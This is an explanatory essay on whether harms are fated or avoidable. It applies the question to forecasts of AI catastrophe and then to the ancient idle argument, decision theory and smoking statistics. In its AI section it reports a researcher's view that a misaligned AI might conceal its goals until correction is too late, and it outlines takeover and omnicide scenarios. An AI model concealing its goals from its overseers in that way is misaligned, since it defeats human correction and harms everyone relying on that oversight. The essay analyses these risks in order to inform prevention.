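# Possible threats and determined outcomes, and whether safeguards can prevent harm from advanced AI

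## What makes a harm determined, possible or avoidable

A warning of future harm can mean that the harm will happen whatever anyone does, or that it will happen unless somebody acts. Doctors, engineers and insurers have long had to distinguish the two. The distinction now matters in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers warn that future systems could kill nearly everyone or permanently take control from people.

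Saying that something might happen expresses uncertainty about it. It doesn't imply that we can prevent it, since plenty of things that might happen are beyond anyone's power to prevent. Saying that something will happen also doesn't imply that it will happen whatever we do. Someone who says that a friend will miss the train usually believes that the friend could still catch it by leaving now.

News reporting can confuse a forecast of what will happen under certain conditions with a claim that it will happen regardless. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario in which AI development ends in disaster. The news site Semafor describes it as a prediction of what happens if AI progress "continues unchecked", then reports that the group's critics dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity. Superintelligent AI means AI that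 far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and no example is known to exist. Even if the critics are right that nothing is inevitable, the forecast about unchecked progress could still be correct.

### Certainty and influence

Any harm can be classified by whether it is certain if nobody acts and whether any action changes its probability. These properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

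| Harm | Certain if nobody acts? | Does any action change its probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain damage from untreated phenylketonuria | Very nearly | Yes |
| Huntington's disease, before any treatment | Yes, in carriers of the full mutation who live long enough | No |
| Lung cancer in a smoker | No | Yes |
| A nearby supernova | No | No |

Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down one component of protein, and a special diet from soon after birth prevents most of the damage. Huntington's is an inherited disease that destroys nerve cells in the brain. A smoker may well die at ninety of something else, but stopping lowers the risk. As for the supernova, a star might explode close enough to harm life on Earth, and nobody can do anything about the star. (People might shelter from the effects. That would change the size of the harm and leave the chance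 of the explosion where it was.)

A *determined outcome* is a harm that will happen whatever anyone does from a stated time on. Of the four examples, only Huntington's disease without treatment qualifies. Phenylketonuria doesn't, because the damage is almost certain only if the parents and doctors do nothing. A *possible threat* is a harm that may or may not happen, which covers both the smoker's cancer and the supernova.

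A harm is *choice-dependent* if its probability depends on what people do. It is *avoidable* only if a stated person or group could, by a stated time, do something that would prevent it or make it much less likely. If the best anyone can do is lower a risk from 50% to 49%, the harm is choice-dependent, but hardly anyone would call it avoidable. A *safeguard* is any measure people take to make a harm less likely or less severe, including not building the dangerous thing.

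The phrase "from a stated time on" is there because a harm's category can change over time. The diet that protects an infant cannot undo the damage in an adult who never followed it, and a new drug can turn a determined outcome into a choice-dependent one.

### Avoidable by whom, by when and with what means

A claim that a harm is avoidable is incomplete unless it says who could prevent the harm and how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, suggested asking people for the minimum policy that would prevent it. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks "Whose policy?" It could be that of the United Nations, American regulators, a charitable foundation, or the twenty most senior people at each of the top twenty laboratories. The commenter adds that several measures might be enough together even if none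 is enough alone, so a search for one decisive measure could miss the realistic answer.

Whether a harm counts as avoidable can depend on who is acting. One ordinary citizen, however well or badly she acts, may shift the risk of an AI catastrophe by far less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the outcome is almost entirely outside her control. Two large governments acting together may have much more control over the same risk.

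Safeguards need to be described with the same care. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sets a demanding standard for this. It defines a monitoring policy by the rule for detecting a failure, the rule for responding, the authority to respond, and the delay. The policy works only if somebody detects the failure, acts in time and contains it. The probability of all three is d × t × c, where each factor is the probability that one step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. With invented values of 90%, 70% and 80%, the product is about 50%, so the safeguard fails about half the time even though each step is fairly reliable. *R-BED* also notes that a burst of failures with a common cause can use up all the capacity to respond, in which case the policy lowers the average loss but not the worst-case loss.

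The deadline for preventing a harm may be the hardest part to state. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, says that a capable AI system whose goals differ from its makers' might hide this until it no longer needs to, so that people discover the failure too late to correct it. If he is right, the deadline could pass without anybody noticing.

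Whether an outcome is avoidable also depends on exactly which event is meant. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. On that account, its arrival is fixed, but its date and consequences are open. This may not be quite the group's own position, since its plan allows a pause to continue indefinitely if the safety problems remain unsolved.

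### Could be avoided and will be avoided

Even if a particular group could prevent a harm by taking a specific measure by a certain date, it may not do so. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a verified agreement under which the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040, but describes it as "what we think should happen, not what will happen".

Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) if they had enough time and carried out Plan A really well. Overall, though, he expects that they will not solve it in time. These views are consistent because he is much more pessimistic about whether anybody will carry out the plan than about what it would achieve.

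### The overall probability

The two estimates combine by simple arithmetic. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of a harm given that people take, or do not take, a stated action. An *unconditional forecast* is the overall probability, which already includes a guess about what people will do. For a single safeguard that people either adopt or do not:

P(harm) = P(harm with safeguard) × P(safeguard adopted) + P(harm without safeguard) × P(safeguard not adopted)

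If the risk is 1% with the safeguard and 20% without it, and the chance of adoption is 30%, the overall risk is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.143, or 14.3%.

An overall probability, taken alone, is no evidence on whether a harm is choice-dependent. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 1% with the safeguard and 20% without it. One trusts governments and puts the chance of adoption at 90%, which gives an overall risk of 2.9%. The other puts it at 10%, which gives 18.1%. Their overall figures differ by a factor of six, although they agree about the technology and the safeguard. A third person might think the safeguard worthless and put the risk at 14.3% with or without it. Her figure would match the original overall estimate, even though she rejects both the 1% and the 20%.

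This is the main difficulty with "p(doom)", the informal term for a person's probability that AI will bring about an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate it, and that each estimate combines personal judgements about several things, including how hard alignment is and how capable governance will be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates of about 10 to 25% from the heads of leading AI companies and less than 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It models LeCun's figure with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", which is a forecast about people's choices at least as much as about machines.

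A comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because p(doom) is not conditional on any response, people hear it as a constant of nature, which creates a sense of futility. That is a fair complaint about the effect on listeners, but it is not a reason to avoid overall forecasts. A general can estimate the chance of losing a war even though it depends on his own decisions. To choose between two plans, though, he needs the chance of losing under each.

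In a summary of the same interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it, and a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. If that chance is set at 50%, the lowest value his words allow, the formula gives an overall risk of about 48% when adoption has a 5% chance and 43% when it has a 20% chance. This calculation is rough because total catastrophe and loss of control are not the same event, and conditions without Plan A could differ from those at present, since governments might agree on something weaker. On these numbers, the agreement would cut the risk by 35 percentage points, but quadrupling its chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by only about five, so the overall figure alone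 can make the agreement seem unimportant.

People can also disagree about the conditional forecasts themselves. A commenter under the announcement of *AI 2040* doubts that limits on giant data centres would be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that it makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. This doubt is about the risk with the safeguard in place, so better evidence on whether Washington and Beijing will sign would not settle it.

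Conditional figures have a trap of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that a catastrophe, once it occurs, ends in permanent ruin, and warns that the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and that half of all catastrophes would be permanent, which makes a 5% risk of permanent ruin. A new safeguard then stops most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the permanent ones, so that the chance of any catastrophe falls to 4%, of which three quarters would be permanent. The share that is permanent has risen from 50% to 75%. The risk of permanent ruin by this route has fallen from 5% to 3%. (The paper keeps a separate term for permanent ruin that arrives without any such catastrophe, and a full comparison has to include it.)

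### Why a gap between two forecasts is not yet an effect

The difference between two conditional forecasts, one with a safeguard and one without, may not be the effect of the safeguard, because people who take a precaution may differ in other ways from those who don't. If the forecast risk is 20% without the safeguard and 1% with it, the safeguard may not reduce the risk by 19 percentage points.

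A smoke alarm can limit the damage from a fire, but it cannot stop a fire from starting. In a hypothetical group of 200 households, 100 are cautious and have a 2% chance of a fire over ten years, while 100 are careless and have a 10% chance. Eighty of the cautious households own an alarm, but only twenty of the careless ones do. Over the ten years, fires therefore start in 3.6% of the homes with alarms and 8.4% of the homes without. Both conditional forecasts are accurate, and an insurer could use them to set premiums. But buying an alarm does not change a careless household's 10% chance of a fire.

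The bias can run the other way. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure pills to people who are already at risk of a stroke, so the people who take the pills may have more strokes than the people who don't, even if the pills work. In either case, one needs to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people if they had acted differently. A decision about whether to adopt the safeguard requires this counterfactual, although the formula for the overall probability holds without it, whatever the reason for the gap between the two forecasts.

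The problem is severe with AI because nobody can compare a hundred worlds with a treaty to a hundred without one. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in his case with the most political will, which has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% in the case with the least, which has almost no dedicated effort. Some of the 68-point gap is presumably due to the safety work, but some could be due to other differences in a world where governments were willing to cooperate that much, such as more careful companies. The gap may also understate the effect of the safety work, because governments might agree to strong measures only after a frightening accident, which would itself be a sign that the systems are hard to control.

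One remedy is to hold the facts about the technology fixed and vary only the response. Another commenter on the LessWrong post recommends something close to this, saying that the useful numbers are the probabilities of a bad outcome given both a particular set of facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

Holding the facts fixed can also make the effect of a safeguard clearer than the risk itself. Suppose the risk without a safeguard is somewhere between 2% and 40%, and the safeguard halves it, whatever it is. The risk with the safeguard is then between 1% and 20%, and the safeguard removes between 1 and 20 percentage points, because both ranges depend on the same unknown quantity. Somebody who treats the ranges as unrelated and subtracts them will find that the safeguard might remove as many as 39 points or add as many as 18, and may conclude that nobody knows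 whether it helps. *R-BED* makes the same comparison for a hypothetical monitoring policy. The avoided loss lies between 252 and 6,912 units when the shared uncertainty is handled once, but between −7,976 and 11,576 when the two losses are bounded separately. This works only if we know that the safeguard halves the risk, and for most AI safeguards that is in dispute.

### The claim about AI

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people. They present these outcomes as "possibilities that we can work to avoid" and state that they are not inevitable.

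We can sort possible omnicides by who intends to kill: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems. These five categories cover every case, and they do not overlap if each scenario is assigned to the first category that fits. The probability of omnicide is therefore the sum of the five categories' probabilities. A safeguard that eliminates one category leaves the other four, and may slightly increase their probabilities, since people who survive one danger remain exposed to the rest.

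Their stories are most useful for showing when harm can still be prevented. In the one where nobody intends harm, robots first become popular assistants, then acquire legal rights, and then make up most of the workforce, the consumers and the electorate. Solar panels replace crops on farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. They protest only after they have lost all economic and political power. Legislators could have refused the robots legal rights at the start of the story, but by the end no human institution can do anything. In the story about states, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Leaders who later want to reverse the escalation find that doing so is difficult in practice and makes them look weak.

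A story can show that an outcome is conceivable and that, within the story, an earlier choice would have changed it. It cannot show how likely the outcome is, or that anyone in the real world could make that choice. Critch and Tsimerman say that there are many potential solutions if people now alive are attentive and cooperative enough. They are claiming that prevention is possible, without predicting whether it will happen. They deliberately offer no solutions in the article. They say that most solutions involve a balance between security and liberty, and that every means of preventing omnicide requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere. They leave the political question of where that power should lie to others.

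## The ancient argument that calling a doctor is pointless

Critch and Tsimerman assume that people's choices affect what happens to them. Ancient philosophers discussed a short argument against this assumption. If the argument were sound, every precaution would be pointless. Almost nobody has accepted its conclusion, but its flaw is harder to identify than one might expect. Similar reasoning appears today, for instance in some claims that AI is inevitable.

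The earliest complete version to survive comes from the Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), a work of 44 BC that H. Rackham translated in 1942. Suppose that you are ill. The argument then runs:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
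4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Greek philosophers called this the *idle argument*, since anybody who followed it would do nothing at all.

The argument poses a problem even for readers who don't believe in fate. Cicero points out that one can leave out the word "fated" and say instead that the statement "you will recover" has been either true from all eternity or false from all eternity, and the rest of the argument stays the same. It then requires only that statements about the future are already true or false, even if nobody knows which, and many people would grant that.

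The third-century Christian theologian Origen answers with a parody in *Against Celsus*. If it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. If it is decreed that you won't have children, you won't have them whatever you do. So there is no point in sleeping with a woman. The parody has the same form as the original argument and reaches an absurd conclusion, so the original must also be flawed, although the parody doesn't show which step is faulty.

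By the same argument, the infection also made no difference, since either you were going to fall ill or you weren't. Berkovski, in *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, argues that anyone who derives fatalism from logic alone must deny that anything causes anything. A patient who worries about an infection already believes that one event can cause another, and he has no reason to make an exception for doctors.

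### Chrysippus's reply

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school of philosophy in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not reject the third step. He objected instead to the words "whether or not you call a doctor".

Chrysippus said that some events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die on that day whatever he does. Other events are "co-fated", which means fate settles them only together with something else. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it would be wrong to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because fate has settled that too. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover through a doctor's treatment, in which case calling the doctor is fated too.

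These examples are stronger than the case they are supposed to explain, because nobody can wrestle without an opponent, but plenty of people get over an illness without a doctor. Chrysippus's example of a coat is closer. The coat's survival is fated together with its owner's care, though a neglected coat might last for years. The reply shows that a recovery can be certain and still depend on the doctor. This defeats the argument's first step, which has to hold for every illness. It doesn't settle whether a particular patient needs a doctor, which is a medical question.

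It can be just as hard to know which events are simple. Socrates' death is a doubtful example, since its timing depended on an Athenian jury condemning him and on his refusing his friends' offer to help him escape.

An opponent could apply the same argument to the decision, saying that either you are fated to call the doctor or you are fated not to, so you needn't bother to decide. Chrysippus can give the same answer, because calling the doctor is co-fated with deciding to call him. The German philosopher Leibniz made this point in 1710, writing that an event will happen because people do what leads to it.

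### What "necessarily" applies to

A more general diagnosis concerns the word "necessarily". Compare two statements:

- Necessarily, if you will recover, you will recover.
- If you will recover, you will necessarily recover.

The claim "necessarily, if you will recover, you will recover" is true only because it is empty, and it would hold for any event. The claim "if you will recover, you will necessarily recover" is substantial and does not follow from the first. In logical notation, with p for "you will recover" and □ for "necessarily", the first is □(p → p) and the second is p → □p. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but a particular bachelor isn't necessarily unmarried, since he could have married.

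In the idle argument, "necessarily" amounts to "whichever choice you make". If you will recover, then trivially you will recover, and you will either have called a doctor or not. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that you would recover on either choice. The step from one claim to the other looks harmless because the phrase "whether or not you call a doctor" can express both.

Origen draws nearly the same distinction. Celsus, a pagan critic of Christianity, had argued that if Jesus was a god, his prediction that a disciple would betray him had to come true "by all means", and so Jesus had made the disciple a traitor. Origen replies that the phrase has two meanings. If it means "necessarily", he rejects the claim, because Judas could have acted otherwise. If it means only that the betrayal would in fact happen, he accepts the claim, which then doesn't undermine his position. He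 adds that a prediction doesn't cause what it predicts.

Aristotle discussed the problem in the fourth century BC with the example of a sea battle. There must either be or not be a sea battle tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that a battle is necessary, or that its absence is.

The logician Diodorus held that only what is true or will be true is possible. On his view, a harm that never happens was never possible. Chrysippus disagreed, and said that a jewel can be broken even if nobody ever breaks it. Cicero thought that people who call the future unchangeable are only explaining what words mean. If "he will come" is true, it is as unchangeable as "he has come", but this gives nobody a reason to fear fate.

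### Dummett's air raid

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) remarks that the argument still occupied philosophers in the 1990s. It has also had followers outside philosophy. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the British philosopher Michael Dummett recalls that it was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either he will be killed by a bomb or he won't. If he will, his precautions will fail, and if he won't, he doesn't need them. Londoners even said of individual bombs that each one either had your number on it or didn't.

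The Greek philosopher Epicurus answered the argument by denying that statements about the future are true or false yet. Dummett thinks this achieves little, because the fatalist can start again with "Either the statement that you will be killed is going to become true, or it is going to become false." To block this version too, someone would have to claim that the future tense only ever describes present tendencies, as it does when a newspaper announces that a marriage "will not now take place". But a man who bets that the marriage won't take place is talking about what will actually happen, and he wins or loses depending on whether it does.

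Dummett finds the mistake in the word "if". Suppose the man goes to the shelter and survives, while a bomb destroys his bedroom. The fatalist infers "if he does not take shelter, he will not be killed" from "he will not be killed". This inference is correct in a weak sense of "if", in which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Any conditional with a true second part is then true, but so is any conditional with a false first part. Since the man does take shelter, it is also true in this sense that if he does not take shelter, he will be killed. Both conditionals are true, so the fatalist's conditional does not show that the shelter was useless.

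This refutes the fatalist, but it doesn't show that the shelter helped. In the weak sense of "if", the man would also have been killed if he had not crossed his fingers, provided that he did cross them. To distinguish shelters from crossed fingers, one needs to know what would have happened to him in bed. Anyone deciding whether to build shelters therefore needs a stronger sense of "if". Dummett doesn't need one for his purpose, and he avoids relying on it because it is notoriously hard to explain.

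Dummett's main interest was in a parallel argument about the past. A father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and prays that his son did not drown. He might believe that God knew in advance that he would pray. Someone tells him that his son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. This argument has the same form as the one about the bomb, and Dummett concludes that it fails for the same reason. Most people will still think that the prayer comes too late, but their reason must be that causes do not work backwards in time. That is a belief about how the world works, and the fact that the son either drowned or did not doesn't support it.

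### The same mistake in a decision table

The argument can seem sensible when the precaution costs something. Suppose recovery is worth 100 on some scale and the doctor costs 5.

| | You recover | You do not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 95 | −5 |
| Do not call | 100 | 0 |

Whether or not you recover, you are better off without the doctor's bill. Decision theorists say that not calling the doctor *dominates* calling, because it is better in either case, and so it can seem better overall.

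Now suppose that the chance of recovery is 90% with the doctor and 40% without. The expected value of each choice, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is:

Calling: 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × (−5) = 85

Not calling: 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 0 = 40

Calling is better by 45 overall, although it is worse in both columns. Comparing the rows one column at a time gives the wrong answer because it holds the column fixed, and the main benefit of a doctor is that he may move you from the second column to the first.

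The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey discusses the mistake in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". In one of his examples, a country would be better off without nuclear weapons whether or not war comes, and someone concludes that it should disarm. Jeffrey points out that this argument needs an extra premise, that war is equally likely whether or not the country disarms. Supporters of deterrence would reject the premise because they think the weapons make war less likely. A supporter of disarmament might defend it by arguing that the weapons make accidental war more likely by as much as they make deliberate war less likely. That may or may not be true, and comparing the outcomes doesn't establish it.

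One can also repair the table itself, by choosing columns that the decision does not affect. If the doctor never makes anyone worse, the figures of 90% and 40% mean that there are three possibilities:

| | You would recover anyway (40%) | You would recover only with a doctor (50%) | You would not recover either way (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 95 | 95 | −5 |
| Do not call | 100 | 0 | 0 |

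The expected values are still 85 and 40, but now neither row is better in every column. The important column is the middle one, which covers patients who recover only if they call a doctor. The original table puts these patients under "you recover" if they call and under "you do not recover" if they don't, so the fatalist never compares the 95 they get by calling with the 0 they get by not calling. Chrysippus's co-fated recovery and Dummett's man in the shelter both belong in the middle column.

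The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of decisions on tables in which the act does not change the probabilities of the columns. Charlow (2022) argues in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* that there is a reason in logic itself for this restriction, and that a person can accept the premises of a spurious dominance argument without being committed to its conclusion.

Jeffrey's remedy was to keep the outcomes as columns and weight them, for each act, by their probability given that act, as in the calculation above. This works for the doctor, but it can mislead when an act is a sign of an outcome and has no effect on it. In a later chapter of *Decision*, Jeffrey takes up the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion from the 1950s that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. (The evidence went against Fisher, but the hypothesis is still useful as an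 example.) Jeffrey supposes that 30% of people carry the gene, that 90% of carriers and 50% of others smoke, and that 20% of carriers and 1% of others get cancer. Then 9.3% of smokers and 2.5% of non-smokers get cancer, even though giving up smoking would protect nobody in this example.

In this imaginary case, the correct columns are "has the gene" and "does not have the gene". No choice can change which column a smoker is in, so somebody who enjoys smoking might as well continue. Jeffrey acknowledges that such problems led many philosophers to think his rule works only under special assumptions about causes. They proposed *causal decision theory*, which judges an act by what it would cause. He doubts that the smoker faces a real decision. If she believes Fisher, he thinks, she is mostly finding out what her genes have already disposed her to do.

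The doctor's 90% and 40% therefore have to be the same patient's chances of recovery with and without treatment. Comparing the recovery rates of people who happen to call a doctor and people who don't could be misleading in the same way as comparing the fire rates of homes with and without smoke alarms.

### When a precaution really is pointless

The conclusion of the idle argument is sometimes correct. Suppose recovery is worth 100, the doctor's fee is 5, and the chance of recovery is p with the doctor and q without. Calling is then worth 100p − 5 and not calling is worth 100q, so calling is better only if the doctor raises the chance of recovery by more than five percentage points. If p and q are equal, calling him wastes the fee.

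Calling a doctor is pointless if the patient's chance of recovery is the same with or without one, whether that chance is zero or 40%.

Calling a doctor may be sensible even when p and q are equal. A doctor who can't cure a patient may still relieve his pain, in which case the "you do not recover" column should have different values for treated and untreated patients. The argument against calling works only if the precaution changes neither the probability of the harm nor its severity.

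An overall forecast can make a precaution look pointless when it isn't. A patient who is 95% likely to call the doctor might have an overall chance of recovery of 87.5%. If he hears this figure and decides he doesn't need help, his chance falls to 40%, because the figure assumed he would probably call.

The oracle Laius received, which Origen quotes from a Greek tragedy, was not open to this misunderstanding because its forecast was conditional. It told him not to have children and warned that if he had a son, the son would kill him. Origen observes that the oracle would not have told Laius to do something impossible, so Laius must have been able to remain childless.

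### Whether determinism rescues the argument

So far the fatalist has relied on logic, but he might do better to appeal to physics. Carneades, who headed Plato's Academy in the second century BC, was dissatisfied with Chrysippus's reply and offered an argument he thought more rigorous. According to Cicero, he argued that if everything has earlier causes, then all events belong to one tightly woven web, so everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Carneades was sure that something is in our power, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate.

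*Determinism* is the view that, at any moment, only one future is physically possible. Philosophers who think determinism would rule out free will are called incompatibilists. Vallicella sets out a modern version of their reasoning in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and events in the distant past completely fix whether I go or stay. Neither the laws nor the distant past is up to me. So things that are not up to me fix whether I go or stay, and my action isn't free.

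The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this reasoning. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he argues that a deterministic world can contain plenty of avoidable harm, and he calls determinism "the friend, not the foe, of those who dislike inevitability". *Why would Mother Nature bother*, in the *London Review of Books*, quotes this line with some scepticism. Steward analyses Dennett's argument in detail in *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006).

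Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its current state, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules are deterministic, but they allow stable patterns with distinctive abilities. A "glider" of five cells travels across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Enthusiasts design patterns that survive by dodging, deflecting or consuming whatever would damage them. Dennett concludes that things can avoid harm in a deterministic world, that whatever they avoid is avoidable, and that therefore not everything in such a world is inevitable.

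Dennett imagines a critic who says that real avoidance means changing what was going to happen. He replies with the example of a baseball flying towards your face. You see it and duck. The ball was never going to hit you, because seeing it was going to make you duck, but you still avoided it.

Steward objects that this doesn't establish Dennett's conclusion. She argues that only things that happen can be inevitable, and the ball did not hit you. An incompatibilist can agree that the blow was avoidable and still maintain that your ducking, like everything else that happened, was inevitable. To answer her, Dennett has to say that the ball could have hit you, which determinism seems to rule out.

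For Dennett, whether something could have happened depends on what one holds fixed. In the narrow sense, it could have happened only if it is consistent with the laws of nature and the exact state of the world just beforehand. If determinism is true, only the actual future passes this test. In the broader sense, something could have happened if it happens in very similar circumstances. We say that a golfer who misses a short putt could have holed it, because he would have if conditions had been very slightly different. In the same sense, a steamship travelling at 20 knots can do 25. Dennett thinks that serious investigators use the broad sense. Steward accepts that this removes the contradiction, but she thinks it leaves Dennett with only a weak version of his conclusion.

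Fischer (2003), reviewing *Freedom Evolves*, defends the narrow sense. He agrees with Dennett that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, and that scientists often have good reason to use broad notions of possibility. But when we think of ourselves as free, he says, we picture several paths that branch off from the actual past under the actual laws of nature. A benefit on some path matters to my reasoning only if I can reach it from where I am. On this view, a creature that avoids a harm in Dennett's sense may still have been unable to do anything else.

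This is a serious objection to Dennett's account of freedom, but it does little to support the idle argument. If determinism is true and the incompatibilists are right, a patient who stays at home could not, in the narrow sense, have called the doctor. It doesn't follow that the doctor would have made no difference. If a drug kills the bacteria that are killing him, it does so in a deterministic world too, and without the drug the bacteria survive. The figures of 90% and 40% describe what happens to patients like him with and without treatment, and they remain correct even if each patient's decision had causes going back to the beginning of the universe.

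An incompatibilist could argue that these figures are of no use to a patient who has only one path open to him. That may be true, but then the advice to stay at home and save the fee is of no use to him either, since it also assumes that he can choose. He doesn't know in advance which path is his, and Dummett notes that when a person intends to prevent something, that intention is his only basis for knowing that it won't happen. The patient still has to decide, and the doctor's record is relevant evidence.

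## Smoking and lung cancer

A smoker deciding whether to quit is in much the same position as the patient deciding whether to call a doctor, but the smoker has better evidence to consult. For more than seventy years, researchers have compared smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked. A smoker's decisions change his risk of lung cancer by a large factor, although most smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do.

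### How anyone could know

Lung cancer was once rare. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that recorded deaths from it in England and Wales rose roughly fifteenfold, from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some of the rise may have come from doctors getting better at recognising the disease. Death records also couldn't show which of many changes in people's lives was responsible. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* lists causes suspected in the 1920s, including tobacco, pollution, poison gas from the First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919.

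To choose between the suspected causes, researchers needed data about individuals. In a *case-control study*, they ask people who have a disease and similar people who don't about their past habits. This is quick because the patients are already ill, but patients may remember their habits differently once they know the diagnosis. In a *cohort study*, researchers record people's habits before anyone knows who will get the disease, then follow them to find out. In 1951 Doll and Hill sent British doctors a questionnaire about their smoking and assembled a cohort of 40,701, whom researchers followed for fifty years.

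None of these studies is an experiment, so smokers might differ from other people in some way that itself causes cancer, such as the gene Fisher suggested. But a gene that caused the disease whether or not people smoked would also have caused it before cigarettes became popular, so it could hardly explain a fifteenfold rise within a generation. It would also have to explain why the risk rose with the amount smoked and, in former smokers, began to decline about five years after they stopped, as Damber and Larsson (1986) found in *Smoking and lung cancer with special regard to type of smoking*, a study of 579 men with lung cancer in northern Sweden.

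### What a smoker gains by stopping

*Smoking, smoking cessation, and lung cancer in the UK since 1950* (Peto and colleagues, 2000) gives the best-known estimates of the benefit. It combined national statistics with two case-control studies of hospital patients under 75. The first, from around 1950, had 1,465 pairs of patients with and without lung cancer. The second, from around 1990, had 982 patients with the disease and 3,185 people without it. The table shows the paper's results for men at 1990 rates. It also includes a figure of about 0.4% for men who never smoked, which *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* (Crispo, Brennan and colleagues, 2004) takes from a large American study. The last column is calculated from the rounded risks.

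| Smoking history | Risk of lung cancer by age 75 | Share of the extra risk avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to smoke | 16% | 0% |
| Stops at 60 | 10% | 38% |
| Stops at 50 | 6% | 64% |
| Stops at 40 | 3% | 83% |
| Stops at 30 | 2% | 90% |
| Never smokes | about 0.4% | 100% |

A man who continues to smoke has about a five in six chance of avoiding lung cancer until age 75. If he stops at 50, his risk of getting it by that age falls from 16% to 6%.

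These percentages give the chance that a man would die of lung cancer by 75 if nothing else killed him first, so the share of smokers who actually die of it by that age is lower. But smoking also causes many of the deaths from other causes that come first. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) estimates that smoking eventually kills at least half of persistent smokers.

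Researchers cannot calculate such percentages from a case-control study alone, because they decide how many sick and healthy people to include. The study can show only how many times more common the disease is among smokers than non-smokers. Researchers can combine this ratio with national statistics to calculate the rate in each group. Suppose that 40% of men of a certain age smoke, that smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, and that the national rate at that age is 86 cases per 100,000 men a year. If the rate among non-smokers is x, then 0.6x + 0.4 × 20x = 86, so x is 10 and the rate among smokers is 200.

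Crispo and colleagues then add up the yearly rates for the five-year age groups. If the sum is C cases per 100,000, the risk by age 75 is 1 − exp(−5C/100,000). C is multiplied by 5 because each rate applies for five years. A sum of 3,500 gives a risk of about 16%.

They applied this method to 6,523 men with lung cancer and 9,468 without it in four countries. The British data were the same as in the 1990 study, but the rest were new. The risk of lung cancer for men who continued to smoke was 15.7% in the United Kingdom, 14.3% in Germany and 13.8% in Italy, but only 6.6% in Sweden. The researchers looked for an error in the Swedish figure and found none, and a later starting age did not fully explain it. Stopping at around 50 removed a broadly similar share of the extra risk in all four countries, from 57% in Italy to 73% in Sweden. A Swedish smoker who relied on the British figures would greatly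 overestimate his risk, but would be about right about the share of it he could avoid by stopping.

The first study also shows that early evidence can badly understate a danger. The risk by age 75 was 6% for male smokers and 1% for female smokers at 1950 rates, but 16% and 10% at 1990 rates. The 1950 figures were lower mainly because many older smokers at the time, especially women, had not smoked cigarettes throughout their adult lives.

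### Which part of the risk is already settled

More recently, Frick, Hallsson and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Adapted Lung Cancer Screening Starting Ages for Former Smokers*, used follow-up data on 86,035 British volunteers aged 50 or over who had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years. Within ten years, 2,109 of them developed lung cancer. Compared with people who still smoked, the rate was 20% lower in those who had stopped within the past five years, 40% lower after six to ten years, 58% lower after 11 to 15 years, and 75% lower after more than 15 years.

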